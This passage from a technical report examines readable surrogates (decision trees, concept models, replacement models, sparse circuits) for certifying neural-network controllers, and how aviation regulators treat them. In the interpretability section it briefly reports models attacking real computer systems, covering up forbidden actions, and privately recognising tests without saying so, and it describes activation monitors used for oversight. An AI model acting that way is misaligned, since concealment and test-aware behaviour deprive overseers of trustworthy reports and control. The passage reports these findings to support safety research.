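5. Start again from step 1. After the last round, keep the tree that did best in validation.

The weight of a state s measures how much a wrong action there could cost:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the expected future reward if the network acts from s onwards. Q(s, a) is the expected future reward if the next action is a and the network acts after that. The minimum is over all actions a. At 30 m/s with a gap of 57 m, the braking car can only just stop. Waiting a tenth of a second uses up 3 m and causes a crash, so the weight is high. At 10 m/s with a gap of 90 m, one decision makes hardly any difference, so the weight is close to zero.

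The weight can also be zero when a crash is unavoidable, as it is at 39 m/s with a gap of 7 m. If the reward counts crashes but not their severity, VIPER will give such states no weight, although the 90 m requirement applies to them. To prevent this, the engineer would have to include impact speed in the reward.

VIPER gives more weight to states where a wrong action would lose more reward, which favors good performance over resemblance to the network. In an artificial example by Bastani and colleagues, one policy differs from the network in a single state and earns nothing. Another differs from the network in every state the policy visits except the last, yet earns almost the maximum. Nobody should deploy the first policy, despite its excellent fidelity.

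| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward | Proved about the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | At five sampled states, small changes don't alter the action |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | Never misses the ball, after a repair |
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 3 | 200 | 200 | Pole stays up for ten steps, in a linear approximation |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | Nothing |

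The rewards in the first three rows are the highest possible. An older method that doesn't use the weights needed a tree with 7,967 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly. Both Pong trees used quantities such as the ball's position and speed as inputs, not pixels.

The repair to the simplified Pong tree is a good argument for deploying trees. A solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The network did not make this mistake, so the extraction had introduced it. Bastani and colleagues found the region where the tree failed, added one node at the top to select a safer action there, and proved within five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. They could not have repaired a network this way, and they had no means of telling whether the network had faults of its own.

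A controller can earn high rewards and still lack properties an engineer wants. On a version of the cart-pole task, neither the tree nor the network was stable, meaning the system did not settle at its target. Bastani and colleagues then extracted another three-node tree from a classical controller instead of a network, and proved that this tree was stable close to the target.

Checking the Atari tree took under three seconds per state. For a network trained on the same inputs, a verifier took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Verifiers have improved greatly since 2018, so the tree's advantage is probably smaller now.

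Later work has criticised VIPER's trees mainly for their size. A person can follow one path through a 769-node tree, but *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that they can't work out the tree's actions unaided. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), the trees are also not the best available for their size. *SPOT* (2025) optimises a tree directly for reward, without a neural network, which is closer to what Rudin recommends.

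### What readability costs a controller

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) converted networks for ten simulated control tasks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves. On five tasks, the tree's average reward was within 3% of the network's, and on one lunar-landing task the tree earned 233 to the network's 149. The trees did far worse than the networks on two simulated robots, earning 5,023 against 8,898 on half-cheetah and 1,815 against 3,917 on a walking robot. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the limit on leaves was responsible. VIPER's half-cheetah tree, which lost only 4% of its network's reward, had nearly five times as many leaves, although it imitated a different network.

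A small average loss can hide a safety problem. On cart-pole, the network scored the maximum of 500 in every trial, while the tree averaged 488 with a standard deviation of 59, so it must sometimes have dropped the pole. Even a tree that keeps the pole up may strain the machinery. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* notes that a tree with fixed forces at its leaves can't hold the pole exactly upright as the network does. Instead, the pole swings within a certain angle while the force keeps changing direction.

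Pruning also risks removing branches that are rarely used but matter for safety. Ringer and Tokic's method removes the nodes that the controller visits least and restores them if the average reward falls too far. On a lunar-landing task, this cut a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 while keeping 87% of its reward. But in a tree that controls a car, the least visited branch might be the one for a child running into the road, and removing it would barely change the average reward.

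The clearest recent figures come from *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* by Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026), who trained a network to adjust an offshore wind farm's output so that the farm pays less for deviating from its announced schedule. They then imitated the network with explainable boosting machines, which add up one curve for each input and one surface for each chosen pair of inputs, so an engineer can plot every part. They tested the controllers in a simulation based on six months of real data from the Belgian grid and a 370 MW farm, but not on the farm itself.

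| Controller | R² with the network's actions | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 1 | 93% |
| Boosting machine with all effects | 0.61 | 89% |
| Boosting machine approved by experts | 0.57 | 82% |
| Tree with three levels of tests | 0.45 | 77% |
| Tree with two levels of tests | 0.38 | 62% |
| Simple price rule, common in industry | – | 54% |

Making the model readable accounted for about four percentage points of the loss. Most of the remaining loss came from removing effects that the experts could not justify to the grid operator. For example, the full model raised output further when the farm was already above schedule, even if it was above schedule only because the forecast was wrong. The difference between the network and the approved model is about €137 per quarter-hour, or €4.8 million a year if the six months were typical. An operator can weigh that sum against the value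 of a controller that its staff understand.

The approved model would explain the network poorly, since it misses 43% of the variation in the network's actions, but it achieves nearly nine tenths of the network's savings when used as the controller. Dmitruka and Freivalds report a similar pattern for their power-grid tree. Its first choice often differed from the network's, but the network's choice was among its top three in 99.9% of test states. They suggest that developers use the network as a teacher during training and leave it out of the product.

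However, the developer can't reuse the network's safety evidence for the tree. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) warns that imitating or compressing a network invalidates any statistical guarantee established for the original. Evidence for the tree doesn't automatically apply to the network either. Farooq and Iqbal verified that their drone trees keep the collision probability at 0.3%, below a limit of 1%, but then had to simulate the original networks to check that the result carried over. The simulated figures differed from the verified ones by less than 0.6 percentage points. If the drones used the trees instead of the networks, that check would be unnecessary, although the proof would still depend on estimates of how neighbouring drones behave.

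### Running both

A developer who wants the network's performance can deploy the network and run the surrogate alongside it as a check. For every input, a short program compares their outputs. The system acts on the outputs if they agree and uses a fallback if they don't.

The fallback can't be the surrogate's answer when the output is yes or no, because the system would then give the surrogate's answer whether or not the network agreed, and the network would have no effect. This is another form of Rudin's dilemma. Falling back on the surrogate makes sense for numerical outputs, where the system can use the network's value if it is within a set distance of the surrogate's. It also makes sense if the surrogate stays in control for a while after a disagreement.

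For yes-or-no decisions, the system needs a safe action. If that action is braking, the comparison logic becomes "brake if either model outputs 'brake'". The tree meets the 90 m requirement, so the car does too, whatever the network outputs. The trace can end in the tree and one line of logic, both of which a reviewer can read. The reviewer no longer needs evidence that the network agrees with the tree.

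Disagreement now reduces availability, the share of time in which the system does its normal job. With the 32-interval tree, evenly spread inputs and ten decisions a second, the system would fall back up to 281 times an hour. If the fallback is to hand control to the driver, she would have to take over every 13 seconds on average at that rate. If the fallback is to brake, the reduction is much smaller, because the network is braking anyway in about half of the disagreements, and in the others the car starts to brake at most 3.1 m sooner.

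The tree with lowered thresholds works even better. The original network brakes whenever this tree does, so the tree never intervenes. If the car instead had the faulty network that ignores gaps of 5 to 10 m at 38 to 40 m/s, the tree would brake in exactly those situations, and the 90 m requirement would still hold.

This arrangement is a special case of what control engineers call the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that the architecture combines a high-performance controller, a simpler one that engineers can verify, and a decision module. The module switches to the simpler controller when the high-performance controller's actions might become unsafe, and switches back once the system is safe and stable. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes a version in which the high-performance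 controller is a neural network.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the safe controller in a Simplex design only has to keep the system safe or return it to safety. It doesn't have to imitate the network. For the braking car, an engineer could derive "brake if d < v²/16" from the physics of stopping, without extracting anything from the network. The rule's fidelity to the network would then affect how often it interrupts the network, but not whether the car is safe.

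A hand-written check has another advantage, because an extracted tree can inherit the network's faults. Suppose a network never brakes between 20 and 21.25 m/s. The tree has an interval for those speeds and would learn not to brake there either, so comparing the two would raise no alarm. *GURU* (2026), a design for supervising AI agents in engineering, cites experience from the nuclear industry, where the main concern is a software fault shared by every copy of a program. The established defence is to use different designs. With an extracted tree, only the reviewer can catch a shared fault. She would notice a branch that never brakes in a tree with 64 leaves, but might miss it in one with 4,000.

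Two models that use the same measurements share any error in them. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the camera reports a gap of 60 m when the true gap is 10 m, neither the network nor the tree will brake. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) addresses this with a separate monitor made of readable fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly true. The rules describe when the car's perception is likely to be unreliable.

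A system can also choose between the models without comparing their outputs. Vidal and Ferry describe hybrids in which a readable model handles one region of the inputs and a more complex model handles the rest. The ACAS Xu hybrid uses proofs to divide inputs between its lookup table and its networks in a similar way. Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026) use statistics instead in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*. A small classifier predicts whether the surrogate is good enough for each input. If none of 300 test cases sent to the surrogate turns out badly, they can say with 90% confidence that at most 0.76% of such cases will. Choosing without a comparison avoids running both models, but it gives no warning when the chosen model is wrong.

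### What a certifier can conclude

The same tree supports different conclusions depending on its role in the product.

| | Explanation | Deployed controller | Runtime check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What runs in the car | Network | Tree | Network, tree and comparison logic |
| Where the trace ends | Tree, plus evidence of agreement | Tree | Tree and comparison logic |
| What follows if the tree meets a requirement | Nothing about the car until agreement is shown | The car's decisions meet it | The car's decisions meet it, if the fallback enforces it |
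| Effect of a disagreement | Weakens the evidence | None, as there is no network | Triggers the fallback |
| Main cost | Proving or measuring agreement | Lost performance | Lost availability and a second model |

The condition on the fallback matters for a requirement like SMIRK's, which is to brake if and only if a collision is imminent. A check that adds braking can enforce the "if" but not the "only if". To prevent needless braking, the logic would have to override the network's braking whenever a surrogate tree classifies the road as clear, and one error in that tree could cause a crash. A cautious developer would record such cases instead of acting on them, so the surrogate would still serve only as an explanation for that half of the requirement. The developer would need other evidence that the network doesn't brake for billboards.

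A certifier could therefore ask for a deployed tree first, and accept the other arrangements only if the tree performs too poorly. Rudin proposed a rule that would help the certifier decide, under which any organisation that introduces a black-box model must report how accurate readable models are on the same task. For the wind farm, the readable model's accuracy is 82%, against 93% for the black box. For the braking network, the developer would have to report that one line of arithmetic performs as well as the network.

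## Does the approach reach networks that handle images and language?

The braking tree is readable because the network's inputs, speed and gap, are named quantities. The inputs from a camera are pixel brightness values. Even a small colour image of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 of them, and a tree fitted to them might test whether the red value in row 88, column 131 is above 0.6. A reviewer cannot compare that test with "stop for crossing pedestrians", and if the camera tilts slightly, the same test applies to a different part of the scene. Trees fitted to text are no easier to read. A language model's inputs are tokens (words or pieces of words), and a rule about whether the fourteenth token is "not" reveals little about how the model handles a sentence.

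Engineers therefore write such surrogates in terms of features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that seem to stand for something, such as a wheel or the name of a city. In the rule "brake if there is an upright figure in the lane", "upright figure" is a name someone gave to one of these patterns. This adds a link to the trace, because an engineer has to show that the pattern means what its name suggests, as well as that the rule gives the same answers as the network.

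### Surrogates built from visual concepts

Researchers who work on images usually call the named features concepts. To build a concept-based surrogate for a pedestrian detector, an engineer would:

1. Choose a layer of the network and run several thousand street images through it. For each patch of an image, the layer produces a list of numbers, its activations.
2. Search these lists for a few dozen patterns that keep recurring.
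3. Show a person the patches in which each pattern is strongest, and ask her to name it.
4. Fit a small tree that predicts the network's answer from the strengths of the patterns.
5. Measure the tree's fidelity on new images, and how often each pattern appears exactly when the thing it is named after does (concept accuracy).

For the search, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2021), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, factorise the activations:

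A ≈ U × W

Each row of A holds the activations for one patch, each row of W is a concept, and each row of U gives the amount of each concept in a patch. No entry in U or W is negative, so a patch with legs and a wheel gets a positive amount of both. The engineer can also multiply U by W, feed the result into the rest of the network and see how much its output changes. A large change means the concepts leave out something the network uses.

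She can instead choose the concepts herself, collect labelled pictures of each, and train a simple classifier to read them from the activations. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives an idea of how accurate this is, using 112 attributes of birds, such as wing colour, as the concepts. Classifiers that read the attributes from an ordinary network were wrong about 9% of the time, or on roughly ten attributes per bird. A network trained to detect the attributes was wrong about 3% of the time. But when a network had to identify species from these attributes alone, it misidentified about 24% of birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

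A surrogate can match the network closely and still mislead a reviewer if one of its patterns has the wrong name. Suppose the pedestrian detector has a pattern that appears for 95% of people on foot but only 40% of people in wheelchairs. Somebody looks at the strongest examples, sees people walking, and names the pattern "pedestrian". The tree has a branch that brakes if "pedestrian" is present in the lane. The network relies on the same pattern, so the tree may match it on every image. A reviewer would trace the requirement to that branch and assume it covers wheelchair users, but the car would fail to brake for 60% of them.

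The problem would barely lower average concept accuracy. If wheelchair users make up 1% of the pedestrians in the test images, the pattern detects 94.5% of all pedestrians instead of 95%. The engineer needs labelled pictures of wheelchair users to calculate a separate figure for them, although she doesn't need such labels to measure fidelity.

A name can also make a network look worse than it is. In InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, researchers found a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and it became a famous example of a neuron that responds to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argues that the field misread the evidence. He now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape shared by cats and cars, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology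 Review.

An engineer cannot tell from pictures of cats and cars which name is right, because both names fit those pictures. She would have to show the network V shapes on other objects. To test a "pedestrian" pattern, she would try bollards, lamp posts, and people who are sitting or lying down.

She also needs a control, because people can find meaning in patterns that have none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 study that showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had run many comparisons without correcting for the number. The paper reviews evidence that common methods for explaining neural networks have a similar flaw. They can produce plausible explanations even for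 networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

A simple precaution is to repeat the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the pedestrian detector. If people name the untrained copy's patterns just as confidently, the names are poor evidence about the trained detector. Méloux and colleagues go further, asking researchers to treat every explanation as a statistical estimate, test it against a stated alternative, and report its uncertainty.

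### Replacement models for language

For language models, the closest equivalent of a surrogate is a replacement model, which imitates the network's internal steps as well as its output. In the best-known example, *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built replacement models for a small 18-layer language model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial model.

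A language model predicts the next token. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block of neurons called an MLP, which processes the information at each token. Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

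Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs with a much larger set of features, of which only a few are active at a time. At layer ℓ, the features read the incoming information x:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ · x^ℓ)

JumpReLU sets small values to zero. The features from this layer and all earlier ones then jointly reconstruct the MLP's output:

ŷ^ℓ = Σ W_dec^(ℓ'→ℓ) · a^ℓ'   (sum over all layers ℓ' up to ℓ)

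Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec to bring ŷ close to the real output while keeping most features at zero. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. A version for the 18-layer model has 10 million features and an error of 11.5%.

The replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts that the original completes correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text should be higher. A safety trace would still need much closer agreement. If mismatches were independent, a surrogate that matched each token 99% of the time would reproduce a 100-token answer exactly in only 37% of cases.

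To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a "local replacement model" that gives exactly the same output as the original model. They copy the original's attention patterns and add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output. The exact match doesn't show that the features explain the original model, because the error terms contain whatever the features missed and would give the same match if there were no features at all.

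The researchers use the local model to draw an attribution graph, which shows how active features influence each other and the output. When Haiku completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph shows three main paths. Each runs from a word of the name, through features for writing its first letter, to the answer. A full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers prune it. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses 20% of the explained behaviour, but may still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

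Error terms appear in the graph as nodes with no inputs, so a trace that reaches one stops there. In one published graph, which Ameisen and colleagues offer as representative, 61% of the influence on the output traces back to the words of the prompt. They also gave Haiku a malware request in which the letters were scrambled, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show how the model had recognised the request as harmful. This gap matters to a safety reviewer because attackers deliberately choose unusual prompts.

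The method would leave some gaps even without errors. Because it copies the attention patterns, it can't explain them. For example, Haiku correctly answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph shows that it gave this answer because attention picked out option B, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. The graph also omits inactive features, although a model may give an answer because a "can't answer" feature was inactive.

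The features may also interact differently from the network's own parts. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a replacement with no error on its training data could compute something else on other inputs. They tested this by changing activations in both the replacement and the original network and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The differences then grew with each layer.

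### A label that is always true and still wrong

Addition shows how hard it is to name features accurately, because researchers can check a feature on every possible problem. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. One feature responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, although examples from ordinary text had suggested that it meant "the sum ends in 5".

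The mistake is easy to make because every such sum ends in 5. But 1,000 of the 10,000 problems have a sum ending in 5, and only 200 add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, in either order, so the label covers five times as many problems as the feature. Looking at more examples in which the feature is active would never reveal the error. Somebody has to try other problems that fit the label, such as 32 + 43, and notice that the feature is inactive.

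A feature named "request for a dangerous chemical" could be mislabeled in the same way. If it responds only to requests in English, every example a reviewer sees may still fit the name. Ameisen and colleagues ask how much worse their labels must be for features that represent subtly different kinds of refusal, where nobody can list all the cases.

An attribution graph is also a local surrogate, since it explains one answer to one prompt, whereas a requirement such as "never give instructions for making a nerve agent" applies to every prompt. The replacement model has connections that are the same for all prompts. Ameisen and colleagues could make sense of most of them for addition, but found them hard to interpret elsewhere, partly because of meaningless connections between features that never occur together. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath present replications and extensions of the method by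 researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

### Training a model to be readable

OpenAI researchers tried to make the network itself simpler. Each neuron in most language models connects to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. Only about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models.

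For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could do the task. To remove a part, they fixed its activity at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the model did depend on it.

One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the right quotation mark, single or double. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

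- One neuron detects that a token is an opening quotation mark.
- Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
- At the end of the text, an attention head looks back to the token that the first neuron marked and copies the second neuron's value.
- The copied value determines the closing mark.

A reviewer could follow this as she would source code. She would still have questions if she traced backwards, because the task uses only 9 of the 41 connections between this circuit's main components and the rest of the model, and the other 32 presumably do something else.

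Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and compares the result with a threshold. If the threshold were 0.15, a nested list with two open brackets in 10 tokens would average 0.2, and the model would close both. With two open brackets in 20 tokens, the average would fall to 0.1, and the model would output only one closing bracket, as if the list were flat.

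Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then confirmed it in the complete model. Long nested lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This is perhaps the best evidence so far that a readable account of a language model can serve the purpose of a code review, because the circuit revealed a fault that nobody had observed and the inputs that would trigger it. The task was tiny, though, and interpreting each circuit took a researcher about a day.

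Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues therefore rule out using the method to build, or fully interpret, the most capable models. For existing models, they propose training a sparse model alongside a dense one and connecting the two with bridges. At each step of the computation, a bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training also runs combined models that take some steps from each, and penalises any difference between their output and the dense model's.

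To test the bridges, Gao and colleagues changed one channel in the sparse model from "double quote" to "single quote" and translated the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. A safety case that relied on a bridge would need evidence that the sparse and dense models agree, and two successful changes in four-layer models are very little evidence of that. Gao and colleagues suggest concentrating on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception, and think a sparse model of it could be useful in safety cases.

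### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use their understanding of a network to find a shorter proof that it performs well. The proof is valid for any weights, so a wrong explanation only lowers the guaranteed performance, whereas with the methods discussed so far it could lead a reviewer to accept an unsafe network.

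The network is a one-layer language model that reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. The 151 trained copies were right 99.92% of the time on average. The explanation is that the model gives more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4. For the sequence 39, 39, 39, 40, the model gives about 53% of its attention to the 40 and 47% to the three 39s together, so it narrowly favors the right answer.

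A computer can test all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences, but this soon becomes impossible for longer sequences or larger vocabularies. Gross and colleagues therefore devised 102 ways of proving a lower bound on accuracy with less work. The table shows a few, with bounds averaged over the 151 models.

| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
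| Split the model into three parts and check each separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the account of how it attends and copies | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate two of the parts by simpler ones | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the approximation error | 4 million | 0.0003% |

The model is equally accurate in every row. The shorter proofs check less of it directly and use the explanation to choose what to simplify. Wherever the explanation is incomplete, the proof has to assume the worst possible value. Real networks contain many small contributions that fit no explanation and look like noise. If 100 of them can each shift the result by up to 1 in either direction, they will mostly cancel out, and the total will typically be about 10 or less. A proof that doesn't establish how they combine still has to allow for a total of 100. Gross and colleagues consider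 this the main obstacle to applying the approach to larger networks.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for testing explanations found in other ways, because an accurate and simple explanation leads to a tight bound and a short proof. For safety purposes, the method is attractive because nobody has to trust the names of features. But it needs a precise definition of the right answer, which is available for "output the largest number" but not for "detect every pedestrian". A proved accuracy of 95.3% would also allow one error in every 21 inputs, far more than a braking system could tolerate.

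### Extracting a program and proving it safe

A more ambitious proposal would remove the network from the product. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose training a network on a task, using AI tools to extract what it learned as an ordinary program, and then proving that the program meets its specification. People would not have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because a short, simple program can check it. This extends the argument for deploying the surrogate to the most powerful AI systems.

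Michaud, Liao, Tegmark and colleagues (2024) tried the extraction step in *Opening the AI Black Box*. Their method, MIPS, trains a small recurrent network on a task such as adding binary numbers. It then looks for a way to write the network's internal state as a few whole numbers or bits, which turns the network into a table of states and transitions. Finally, it searches for a short formula that reproduces the table and writes that formula in Python. MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in 2023) solved 30 when asked to write the programs itself. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 could not, and neither solved the other 19.

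These tasks all have short exact solutions, so a developer in 2026 would more likely ask a language model for the program and test it than train a network first. The proposal matters most for tasks where nobody can write the program, such as recognising pedestrians, and MIPS provides no evidence about those. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable language models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, an extracted program would be either too long to read or less capable than the network.

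Andrew Dickson (2024) raises a separate objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. A proof applies to a mathematical model of the world, and no model is accurate enough for most of the dangers people worry about. To prove that a program stops for pedestrians, someone would first have to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, for every kind of weather, clothing and camera fault. That definition is again the missing low-level requirement, and extracting a program does not supply it.

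### Reading the neurons themselves

In late 2026, a few researchers began to argue that language models may not need replacement models. If the network's own neurons were readable, a trace could end in the network itself, and nobody would have to show that a replacement model agrees with it.

Cammarata makes the broadest claims. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense to them. After improvements to the architecture that left the network's size and training data unchanged, he finds 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also thinks researchers can now understand most neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), finds that language models' neurons are rarely active, that short descriptions fit them,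 and that these descriptions help predict when they will respond. One neuron responds to Colorado and occasionally to "Tornado", an exception that a reviewer would miss if given only a one-word label.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried using single neurons for practical tasks. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also provided evidence that most of the "unlearning" methods tested, which are supposed to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, had only hidden it.

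Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and some experts doubt it. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings are understood. The two sides are partly talking about different things. Safety requirements apply to a network's answers, and someone may be able to describe most neurons individually without knowing how millions of them combine to produce an answer.

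### Why Anthropic's team changed course

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed circuit tracing, used to be to understand networks fully by breaking them down into readable components. This has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

Most of Lindsey's reasons concern urgency. Developers currently monitor models largely by reading their outputs and written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. He cites Anthropic's own Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without written reasoning. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar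 change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic's researchers have used to translate a model's activations into ordinary text. The method trains two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this.

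These descriptions are far easier to read than an attribution graph, but they bring back the problem of labels. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. According to Lindsey, such tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, though they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. In a safety case, such a monitor would be more like the safety cage around a pedestrian detector than a readable surrogate. It might raise an alarm when the model behaves suspiciously, but a reviewer could not use it to trace a requirement to the part of the model that meets that requirement.

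## What do certification rules ask for, and where could a surrogate fit?

None of the main safety rules for aircraft and cars requires developers to build a readable surrogate of a neural network. EASA, the European aviation regulator, lists local surrogates as one way to explain single outputs but does not mention global ones, which a trace would need. Aviation guidance that accepts neural networks relies on evidence about the data, the training process and the network's performance rather than traces into the network. Much of this guidance was still in draft in late 2026.

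### The joint aviation standard

In 2019, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee to write a standard for machine learning in aviation. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) summarises the committee's 2021 statement of concerns about gaps in existing standards. In a learned model, the machine develops the low-level design, which is "not directly traceable to functional needs". The committee thus acknowledges much the same gap that Aravantinos and Diehl had described.

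The committee's draft standard, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe, addresses the gap by drawing a boundary around the learned part of the system rather than by providing a readable account of the network. A "machine-learning constituent" consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run, and developers assure it as a single unit. Conventional development applies outside the boundary, and a separate process covers data, training and testing inside it. The 90 m braking requirement would therefore trace to the constituent that contains the braking network, and developers would have to show through testing that the constituent meets it.

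The first issue covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes models that keep learning in service. It also stops at assurance level C. The next table shows what the levels mean. The targets limit how often a failure condition may occur on an aircraft, and do not apply to software alone.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Target per flight hour | Must developers verify traces to low-level requirements under DO-178C? | Does the draft standard cover learned components? |
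|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | Yes | No |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | Yes | No |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | Yes | Yes |
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | No | Yes |

A surrogate that supplied low-level requirements would be of little use at level D, where DO-178C does not require developers to verify those traces. It would be most valuable at levels A and B, but the draft doesn't allow learned components there. That leaves level C, where the draft allows other evidence in place of the traces.

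The committee planned to publish the standard in June 2026, after working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a new target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting material and worked examples are due in June 2027. The committee's 2025 outline does not mention readable surrogates.

### What EASA accepts in place of traces

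EASA published Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper gives guidance that developers can use to prepare for certification until binding rules exist. Its central idea is learning assurance, the planned and systematic work of showing that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements, perform well on new data and keep working under difficult conditions.

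EASA initially excludes levels A and B as well, because nobody has enough experience with the guidance and some methods for the strictest levels do not exist yet. It accepts unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, only at level D. Air traffic control software has its own scales of assurance levels, on which the joint committee's draft goes one step further than EASA.

Much of the tracing applies to the data. Developers must define the operational design domain of the learned component, for example the range of brightness and contrast in its camera images, and trace these parameters to the operating conditions of the whole system. They must also be able to trace data from its origin through every processing step, and show that the datasets are complete and representative. Another objective requires evidence that verification left no gaps in the domain. One way to provide it is to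 divide the domain into boxes, like the 40 cells of speed and gap in the braking example.

According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay about EASA's next draft, the regulator now calls these domain definitions a "proxy" for traceability. A reviewer can use the proxy to tell that the network produced an output under conditions it was designed for, but not why it produced that output. Werner (2026) notes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA gives developers little guidance on how to turn assumptions about a system's operation into learning assurance, and none on which tools and methods to use.

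### Evidence of generalisation

EASA also asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit how much worse a model may perform in operation than it did in development. One of the formulas it suggests is

G < √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

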